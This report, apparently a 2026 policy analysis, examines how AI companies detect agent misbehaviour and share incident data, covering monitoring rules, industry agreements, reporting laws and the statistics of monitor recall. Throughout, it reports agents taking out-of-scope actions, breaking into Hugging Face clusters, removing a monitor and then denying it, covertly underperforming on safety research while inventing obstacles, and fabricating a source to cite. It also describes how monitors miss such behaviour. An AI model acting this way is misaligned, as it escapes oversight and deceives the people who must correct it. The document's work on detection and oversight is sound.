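AISI's incident gives a better estimate of how often such actions occur, because AISI reviewed all 122 runs of its test. It found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs (8%). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while five other models took none in 44 runs. But the runs weren't independent, since some agents found and reused accounts and material that earlier ones had left behind. The rate for Mythos 5 may therefore reflect one persistent agent as much as the model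 itself.

Rates in tests like these are a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI found that models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when given ChatGPT's instructions and software. Stokel-Walker quotes two opposing reactions in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues that people built agents to find exploits, put them in permissive settings and got the behaviour they had asked for. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research takes the behaviour more seriously because it appears in models from several developers, which all have strong financial reasons to prevent it.

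The circumstances of an incident can at least help a company decide what to monitor. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they reasoned. A company could watch long sessions on unsolved tasks more closely, since misbehaviour is more common in them.

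### Changes to monitoring

OpenAI has extended its monitoring to work it previously left unmonitored. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra-class models, it requires this monitoring whenever they use tools. OpenAI is also adding sensors to the computers that run the agents, as well as tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate task should touch.

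OpenAI has also changed its rules for responding to alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and its most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. In June, the on-call staff could let a run continue because they saw no need to stop it, which would not be enough under the new rule.

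A pause within an hour of detection would be a large improvement on what happened on 19 July. It would also have been quick enough to limit the damage at Hugging Face, where agents took nearly 13 hours to get from one compromised machine to control of several clusters. OpenAI is also working on systems that end a test automatically if nobody answers a page, and eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

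The October cases came after OpenAI had announced these rules in August, and they show that requiring a monitor doesn't guarantee that one is running, especially when agents write and launch the software themselves. OpenAI has since changed the automatic reviewer that its internal coding agents must use so that it detects attempts to disable monitoring and stops the work. According to Mynavi News, the company is also building a system to shut down any job without the monitoring required for its type of work. Such a check would be more reliable if it compared a list of running jobs with a list of monitored ones instead of relying on the agents' reports.

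AISI announced that it would introduce monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a test. It is also adding finer controls to its simulated networks, requiring a justification for internet access, and checking that agents can solve each task in the intended way. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that detection after the fact will not be enough on its own.

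On 1 October AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. It has also released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts of a transcript to examine closely. AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time, and may find older incidents with longer delays between occurrence and discovery.

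## What AI companies have shared with each other and with outsiders

In July 2026 Hugging Face and OpenAI compared their findings and discovered that they were investigating the same intrusion. The leading AI developers had had a formal information-sharing agreement since March 2025, but only members of the Frontier Model Forum can use it, and Hugging Face isn't one. The Forum's members have mostly shared information about people who attack or misuse models, while exchanges about models that misbehave on their own have largely taken place outside the Forum.

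### The agreement of March 2025

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement. It covers only serious risks to national security and public safety, such as advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Members can share three categories of information. The Forum doesn't explain whether a model's own unprompted misbehaviour belongs to any of them, so the last column here is an interpretation.

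| Category | The Forum's examples | Would unprompted misbehaviour fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, data poisoning (planting harmful training examples) | Perhaps, as a weakness that compromises the model's safety or intended functionality |
| Threats | People who try to access or manipulate models without permission, and their methods | Probably only if one company's agent attacked another company's model |
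| Capabilities of concern | CBRN weapons, offensive cyberattacks, model autonomy | Yes, if it reveals a dangerous ability |

OpenAI could probably have told the other members about the Hugging Face break-in under the third category, because the break-in revealed what the agents could do. An agent that falsely tells a customer that a refund has gone through would be hard to fit into any category. The agent that removed a monitor in October is a borderline case. It showed a weakness that compromised safety, but all the Forum's examples of weaknesses involve somebody attacking a model.

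Only members may receive the information. In May 2026 the members were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The brief lists nine permitted uses, one of which is to improve systems that detect anomalous behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse. A member may therefore use another member's collection of jailbreaks to improve its own detector, although the agreement doesn't clearly cover examples of the anomalous behaviour itself. The brief also says that anomalies and near misses may be relevant to safety even when too minor for a formal report, and recommends voluntary channels for them. The Forum seems to want companies to share such cases, but it wrote its three categories with other problems in mind.

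The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. The update doesn't give the number of exchanges or mention any unprompted misbehaviour. Three months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had said it was unclear how exactly the agreement was being implemented and used. The update adds a little detail, but outsiders still can't judge how much the members learn from one another. The Forum plans to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership, and possibly with governments later.

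### The Forum's publications and grants

Anomaly detection was on the Frontier Model Forum's founding list of research topics, but the Forum has published very little about it. Its *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by September 2026. None has anomaly detection in its title, and only one, on the chain of thought, has monitoring or monitorability as its stated subject. Six of the briefs have biology or CBRN risks in their titles. Titles are only a rough guide, since a brief on the security of AI agents may also discuss monitoring. But none of the five workstreams the Forum set up in 2024 was on anomaly detection either. They covered biology, cyberattacks, the security of models, safety evaluations and safety frameworks.

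In autumn 2026 the Forum released a common scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Assessors score how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it applies, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The Forum will test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. A similar scale for model misbehaviour would make the companies' severity levels comparable, but the Forum hasn't announced one.

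The Forum's founders and several philanthropists also set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023, with more than $10 million. Its first grants, in 2024, went to evaluations, benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail), according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. In December 2025 the Fund announced 11 more grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals, who received more than $5 million in total. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists one project that is clearly about monitoring, Apollo Research's work on "black box" monitors for scheming, which don't use a model's activations. The Institute for Decentralized AI has a related grant for overseeing networks of agents. Most of the other grantees work on biology, cyberattacks or evaluating agents.

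The announcement doesn't give the size of each grant. If the 11 grants were equal, Apollo's would be roughly half a million dollars, not much more than the cost of the model credits used in METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

### The joint paper and the measurements that followed

The most prominent statement by researchers from competing companies is *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the joint paper of July 2025. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta wrote it with people from UK AISI, Apollo Research, METR, Redwood Research and several universities. They wrote as individuals, so the paper didn't commit their employers to anything. The experts who endorsed it included Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Ilya Sutskever of the company Safe Superintelligence.

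The paper recommends that developers invest in monitoring the chain of thought alongside other safety methods, and consider how their development decisions affect monitorability. To judge those effects, a developer has to measure monitorability before and after a change. The Forum's January 2026 brief, also called *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, turned these recommendations into four industry norms.

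- Developers should create standard tests of monitorability and, where appropriate, publish the results in the documents that accompany their models.
- They should avoid training the chain of thought to "look nice".
- They should prefer designs in which a model has to write out long reasoning, at least until interpretability offers as much insight.
- They should use monitorability scores when choosing training methods, data and designs, and might even give up a small gain in ability to keep the reasoning readable.

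The second and third norms apply only if all else is equal, and a company under commercial pressure will rarely judge that it is. The brief also does not recommend that companies publish their models' raw reasoning, because publication would pressure companies to tidy it up. That reason is sensible, but withholding the reasoning makes it harder for outsiders to check the scores. When OpenAI compared its models with other companies' in December 2025, it could include only outside models whose full chain of thought it could access. These were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by then about ten months old, a small DeepSeek model, and Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

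OpenAI has done the most to provide the measurements. It published its first results in December 2025, released most of the test datasets in April 2026, and reported the decline in GPT-6 Astra although it reflected badly on the model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose on four indicators: whether the reasoning reads like natural language, whether it is faithful, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much the reasoning helps them do so. None of the companies disclosed all four. It also recommends that they give third parties access to the chain of thought, because outsiders cannot check the numbers without it.

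Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, governments, non-profits and universities for *Loss of Oversight*, UK AISI's report of May 2026. They combined the interviews with published research and their own analysis. They examined five sources of evidence about a model: its behaviour, its chain of thought, its activations and internal circuits, its memory, and training that encourages it to be honest. For each, they asked what oversight currently depends on, how it could be lost, and what developers could do to keep it.

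Their conclusion that oversight will probably erode is a forecast based on expert opinion and the literature, although AISI's own tests later in the year supported it. They recommend that developers track and report changes that affect oversight, design their systems to stay open to oversight, and invest in newer methods in case the current ones get worse. The first recommendation closely resembles what the joint paper had asked of companies ten months earlier.

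### Tests of each other's models

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of their first tests of each other's models. Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, summarises them. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily), support for dangerous actions, self-preservation, and the ability to get round safety checks. OpenAI tested whether Claude models followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, and how prone they were to jailbreaks, made-up answers and manipulation.

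Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models, but had concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Most of the models it tested were sycophantic to some degree, and o3 was the exception. The Claude models handled conflicting instructions well and often declined to answer when they might have been wrong. Anthropic did not test GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model, so some of the findings were already out of date when they appeared.

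Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own tests on the other's models, and Anthropic found problems in OpenAI models that were already on the market. But both companies searched for behaviour they had chosen beforehand, so this was an exchange of evaluations rather than joint anomaly detection. They also didn't test each other's monitors, so the results don't show whether either company would notice the same behaviour in real traffic.

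Relations between OpenAI and Anthropic were poor at the time. Earlier that month, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use. The companies don't appear to have held a second round.

Sharing software is easier, because a company can run somebody else's test without revealing its models or its customers' conversations. AISI released Inspect, an open-source framework for building and running evaluations, in 2024. Anthropic released Petri, which is also open source, in October 2025. In Petri, one model plays the users and simulated tools in a long conversation with the model being tested. Another model then scores the transcript for problems such as deception. Petri runs on Inspect, so researchers who already use Inspect can adopt Petri with little extra work.

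Both are mainly testing tools. They can help a developer discover that a model is inclined to deceive, but they don't monitor the model in use. AISI's Transect comes closer to monitoring, since evaluators use it to read records of agents' sessions.

### Access for government institutes

OpenAI and Anthropic have also given government institutes access to models before release. In July 2025, for example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). An attacker could exploit these flaws, but they were not misbehaviour by the model.

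The UK's access to unreleased models became less certain in 2026. Anthropic didn't give AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before launching it on 1 September, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access to the model. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their next models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Politico relied on unnamed sources, and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which describes the report, adds that neither company had replied to ITPro's request for confirmation.

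AISI still has some access. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release, and OpenAI's November documentation for GPT-6.2 includes results from an AISI simulation. AISI found its evidence of declining monitorability in pre-release tests like these, so if it can test only some companies' models, or only after release, it will have more difficulty telling whether the decline is general.

### Embedded evaluators

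On 12 September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. These evaluators could look at transcripts, training data and monitoring records that outsiders normally don't see.

Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture doesn't meet.

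In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. Evaluators with the least access need Anthropic's approval to publish, while those in a middle tier don't, though they are subject to redactions that they too can question in public.

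On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
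| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Four months, with restrictions on using what staff say |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
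| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Two of the OpenAI assessments directly concern detection. Apollo will examine whether models have tried to subvert the company during internal use and whether their reasoning would reveal such attempts. METR will look for failures in the training run that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. If METR searched a random sample of sessions without looking at the monitors' flags, it could estimate the share of real cases that the monitors catch, though the estimate would exclude any cases METR missed. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a wider assessment of the monitors, but not yet on what it will cover.

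The access falls short of what Altman promised. Assessors can't read OpenAI's Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Apollo may publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

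These restrictions matter for detection because an outsider is unlikely to discover some failures from monitoring records alone. During the summer's incidents, the people responding to alerts at OpenAI in July didn't know what another team had seen in May. Finding that kind of failure would require asking the staff or reading what they wrote to each other. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, which may affect the article's tone, but its account of the restrictions largely agrees with the assessors' announcements.

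OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October made the restrictions look worse. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, were contact authors on the 2025 joint paper on the chain of thought. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that they believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Public evidence doesn't settle who is right, but either way, other employees may become more cautious about talking to evaluators.

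By December the arrangements had produced little public evidence about detection. METR's long November report on Anthropic was about how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. At OpenAI, even if the assessments began on the day of signing, Transluce's six-week assessment would not end until late December, and Apollo's four-month assessment would not end until March 2027.

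### Voluntary reports of misbehaviour

Companies can also publish the misbehaviour they detect. On 16 September OpenAI introduced a voluntary procedure for this in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports. Any employee can flag a possible case. Investigators then establish what happened and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to make it public. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no deadline, and they are likely to include the most serious incidents because they may involve harm to third parties.

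One of the six reports describes a model that was being tested on citing public data. When it couldn't find what it needed, it uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates this to October 2025, about 11 months before the public learned of it. OpenAI warns that the reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs, but another company could still use them to search its own logs for agents that create the evidence they cite.

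OpenAI acknowledges that the industry has no common standard for such disclosures, and plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. Until then, each company decides what to publish.

### Duties to report under the law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has required developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services since January 2026. They have 15 days from discovering an incident, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines four kinds of incident:

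- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without authorisation, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The last kind covers some detected misbehaviour even if nobody is hurt, unless it occurred in a test designed to bring it out. The October incident in which an OpenAI agent removed a monitor and later denied doing so comes close to qualifying, because it happened during ordinary coding work. But OpenAI would have to report it only if the agent had used deception to remove the monitor and the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could reasonably argue that neither was true. Most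 of the misbehaviour described so far, including false claims of success and ordinary reward hacking, falls well below this threshold.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents are those that directly or indirectly lead to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. Companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack involving their model.

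The Hugging Face break-in would therefore be more likely to require a report in the EU than in California, although it is less clear how the duty applies to an unreleased model. The EU definition depends on harm, so a company has nothing to report if a monitor stops an agent before it does any damage. Other developers could learn from those cases what a successful detection looks like.

Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the state is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, accusing the company of misleading consumers about its safety testing and creating a public nuisance. The state's attorney general refers to 80 known incidents, but a court could decide both claims without ruling on which of them OpenAI had a duty to report.

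## Would joint research detect more?

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that developers can design better safety measures if they tell each other about incidents and failures, which show where existing measures break down. The Frontier Model Forum also argues that managing these risks requires information to flow between companies and others. Neither measures how much detection would improve, and the improvement depends heavily on what the companies share.

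### Pooling sessions without incidents

Companies could most simply pool their counts of sessions in which nobody found anything wrong. If problems occur at rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The 95% upper bound on the rate of problems is therefore about 3/n, as in the earlier calculation for OpenAI's monitor. A company that finds nothing in 20 million sessions can put the rate below about one in 6.7 million, and three such companies can pool their 60 million sessions to put it below about one in 20 million.

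With recall r, the bound is again 3/(r·n):

| Monitor's recall | One company, 20 million sessions | Three companies, 60 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 6.7 million | 1 in 20 million |
| 50% | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 10% | 1 in 670,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 2.1% | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 420,000 |

The top and bottom rows use figures from real tests. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports 100% recall for a monitor that read full sessions in which the model attacked a decoy server. When OpenAI told the model to do badly on coding tasks and avoid detection, the first layer of its production monitoring caught 2.1% of cases. At 2.1% recall, three companies together have a much weaker bound than one company with a good monitor. Tripling recall, say from 30% to 90%, improves the bound as much as tripling the number of sessions, and a company can do it without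 anyone else's data.

Pooling also gives a bound on the average rate across the companies, but each company most needs to know the rate for its own model. If all the misbehaviour occurred in one company's model, a pooled rate of one in 20 million would mean a rate of one in 6.7 million for that model, which is the bound the company already had. Pooling tells a company more about its own model only if the three models misbehave at similar rates, and they often don't. In AISI's July test, for example, Mythos 5 took out-of-scope actions far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

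The formula also assumes that sessions are independent, which is not true when agents communicate. If agents worked in groups of 1,000 and each group behaved well or badly as a whole, 60 million sessions would amount to 60,000 independent trials, and the upper bound would rise from one in 20 million to one in 20,000. Groups of that size are realistic, since about 1,200 agents made contact before the Hugging Face break-in.

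A case OpenAI has since found shows how misleading a count of zero can be. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying that its researchers noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting nonexistent obstacles when it worked on safety research. In most of these sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. If OpenAI had relied only on its alerts, it could have calculated a very low upper bound on how often this happened, even though its staff had observed it.

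### Pooling known cases

Companies would gain more by pooling confirmed examples of misbehaviour, which they could use to measure recall. If a monitor catches 18 of 20 known cases, its estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 70% to 97%, so it could be missing anywhere from 3% to 30% of cases. If five companies contribute 20 cases each and the monitor catches 90 of the 100, the interval narrows to about 83% to 94%, which means it could be missing 6% to 17%. (These are Wilson intervals, which OpenAI also uses for some of its tests on Astra.)

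This gain is useful to a company deciding whether to rely on a monitor. It makes little difference to the bound on rare events, which changes by less than a factor of 1.4 between a recall of 70% and one of 97%. For that bound, the company mainly needs to rule out a very low recall, such as 2%.

The narrower interval also depends on the 100 cases being a fair sample of the misbehaviour the monitor will encounter. Suppose there are ten cases of each of ten kinds, and the monitor catches all of them except the ten of the kind that matters most. Its overall recall is still 90%. A company should therefore measure recall for each kind separately, which makes the samples small again. Even if the monitor catches all ten cases of a kind, the interval runs from about 72% to 100%.

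Learning about more kinds of misbehaviour is a better reason for companies to pool their findings than gaining precision. With one description from a competitor, a company can start testing its monitor on a kind of misbehaviour it has never seen. For example, OpenAI built a test that presented matching coding tasks to Astra as either safety research or capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when the tasks were labelled as safety research and about 16% when they were labelled as capabilities work. OpenAI's researchers have no evidence that the model did this strategically, and one of them suggests that it found the tasks dubious but didn't want to refuse openly. Any developer could run the same comparison on its own model without knowing why Astra underperformed.

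There is already some evidence that incident descriptions are useful beyond the model that caused the incident. AISI drew on earlier incidents to simulate situations in which GPT-6 Astra could carry out a supply chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that others use. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this activity, and the model may have detected that it was in a simulation, so the percentages don't predict how often such attacks would happen in real use. But they show that a test based on past failures can find the same kind of failure in a new model and measure how its frequency differs between models.

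### What one company can use from another

Companies can share descriptions of incidents more easily than detectors, because a description is about behaviour, while a detector often depends on the model and traffic its developer built it for.

| What a company might share | Can another company use it? | What the other company still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Incident descriptions | Yes | Recreate the situation with its own tools |
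| Rules for responding to alerts | Yes | Adapt them to its own staff and systems |
| Metrics | Yes | Give the monitor the same evidence |
| Test sets | Mostly | Run them on its own model and check the results by hand |
| Labelled examples for a probe | Partly | Train a new probe on its own model's activations |
| A finished probe | Probably not directly | Find a mapping between the two models' activations |
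| A threshold | No | Set a new one on its own traffic |
| A trusted baseline | No | Collect its own normal cases |

A probe's weights correspond to particular activations in a particular model. Another company's model may have a different number of activations per layer, in which case the probe can't be applied to it. Duan and Tsatsos found that probes can still work after some updates, but they tested later versions of the same model, which is a much easier case. A company that receives instructions for building a detector, instead of a finished one, can fit the detector to its own model. But statistical detectors can fail even after refitting, as EleutherAI's did on some tasks with Llama.

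The right threshold for a monitor depends on what a company's customers do. A monitor might flag 0.1% of harmless sessions at a company whose customers mostly write software. At a company whose customers test computer security for a living, the same monitor and threshold might flag 5%, because ordinary work there looks like an attack. The second company would have 50 times as many false alarms for the same number of harmless sessions.

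Test sets transfer better between companies, but their scores need careful interpretation. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on its published tests, read many of the sessions, and found that some of the differences came from the tests themselves. In one set of tasks about whether the model had permission to act, the monitor and the grader sometimes differed on which operation needed permission. OpenAI also leaves out results from outcome-property tests with fewer than three bad cases. Companies that applied different rules on either point could publish different scores for identical behaviour.

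The companies would also have to agree on what the monitor reads. Astra was harder to monitor than Sol from its chain of thought but easier from its actions alone. Without that agreement, two companies could each accurately report that their own model did better by choosing different measures.

### Independent checks and private reasoning

Outsiders can find things that a company's own staff have missed. According to OpenAI, CAISI at first thought the two flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. CAISI's team had specialists in both ordinary computer security and AI agents, and it needed both to see how the flaws could be combined.

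A monitor from another company might add something similar, because it is less likely to share the blind spots of the agent's own model family. It could also help estimate how many cases both monitors missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then checking how many of the next catch are marked. Suppose a company's own monitor finds 60 bad sessions, an outside monitor finds 50, and 40 sessions are in both sets. The company's monitor caught 40 of the outside monitor's 50, so its estimated recall is 80%, and the estimated total is 60 ÷ 0.8 = 75. Together the monitors found 70, so they missed about five.

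The estimate holds only if the monitors' misses are independent. If both overlook the same subtle cases, the calculation leaves those cases out and overstates the company's recall. Taylor recommends research into which monitoring methods tend to miss the same cases. Running several companies' monitors on the same sessions would provide the data.

The outside monitor would work best if it could read the agent's full reasoning, which companies guard closely. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, first seen in early July 2026, to extract this reasoning from its models. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and the reasoning is especially valuable for this because it contains steps that the final answer leaves out. A competitor that received millions of these reasoning records for monitoring would have excellent training material.

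This is probably why OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process full chains of thought only with OpenAI's models. AISI reported that the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare, according to Exame. If AISI uses an OpenAI monitor for OpenAI's agents and another monitor for everyone else's, a difference in the results may come from the agents or from the monitors. An institute has to distinguish between these causes to know whether monitorability is falling across the industry.

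If distillation was OpenAI's concern, the restriction was also broader than necessary. AISI could run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers, and the reasoning would never reach a competitor. But such a model may be too weak to follow the agent, and METR found that weaker monitors miss more. Alternatively, a competitor could install its best monitor in a sealed system run by AISI that returned only verdicts. Both companies would then have to trust AISI, the competitor with its weights and OpenAI with its text.

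Another company's monitor may also have trouble interpreting what it reads. AISI found that Astra's reasoning was compressed and included some unclear phrases, and it expected extra context to explain only some of them. Summaries are safer to share but can be incomplete. In AISI's tests of Astra, OpenAI's interface failed to return up to 80% of the reasoning summaries in long simulated cyberattacks. A monitor that relied on those summaries would have had little to read in the sessions where monitoring mattered.

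### Why a company may monitor too little

Better methods help only if companies use them. Taylor notes that existing techniques could probably have prevented some past oversight failures. The gap in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in is one such failure.

Monitoring takes money and time. OpenAI describes the computing cost of monitoring all of Astra's tool use when customers run it as significant. In August, the company temporarily slowed its work to bring monitoring and security up to standard, as described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The company bears the expense and delay, but much of the benefit goes to other people.

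Suppose monitoring costs a company $50 million a year and prevents $200 million of harm. Of that harm, $30 million would have fallen on the company, through repairs, lawsuits and lost customers, and the rest on outsiders. Monitoring then leaves the company $20 million worse off, even though society as a whole is $150 million better off. These figures are invented, and a single scandal could make the company's share far larger. OpenAI's expansion of monitoring after July suggests that companies respond when an incident becomes public, but they have less reason to respond to harm that nobody will trace back to them.

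Competition adds to the problem because a design that makes a model cheaper or more capable may also make it harder to monitor. OpenAI reportedly built Astra with looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly, so more of the work can happen before the model writes anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, which could lead other companies to adopt the technique. AISI found that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take people about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve only those that take people under four minutes. It warns, however, that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If the gain is real, a competitor that kept all its model's reasoning in text would give up a valuable capability.

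Some people at OpenAI want an agreement for this reason. The Stack reports that Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness for AI that improves itself, called Astra's fall in monitorability important and argued that agreeing is in everyone's interest. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limiting the progress of models until there are more reliable ways to supervise them, according to Exame. OpenAI has also said it will not accept a further loss of monitoring beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that a model is aligned, but outsiders can't hold it to this until they know the limit.

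A common standard would remove part of the disadvantage. The company in the example would no longer lose ground to its competitors if they all spent $50 million on monitoring too. But the monitoring would still save the company itself only $30 million, so it would have the same reason to do the work cheaply, and it would gain more than before by quietly ignoring the standard while others followed it. Inspections would make this riskier, and a law that made companies pay for more of the harm would increase the amount they save by monitoring.

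So far the common standards are voluntary. On 16 October 2026 the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. The practices include testing controls before relying on them and sending agents' network traffic through a monitored gateway. The agencies define a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. On a natural reading, the Hugging Face break-in would count as one incident rather than 700. Companies can still interpret "significant" quite differently, but a shared definition makes it possible to notice when one company's count is implausibly low.

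### Secrets, privacy and competition law

Companies have good reasons not to exchange raw transcripts. A session with an internal coding agent may contain unreleased code and research plans, and a customer's session may contain medical records or another firm's secrets. Removing names doesn't always make a transcript anonymous, because the details of a task can identify the person who set it.

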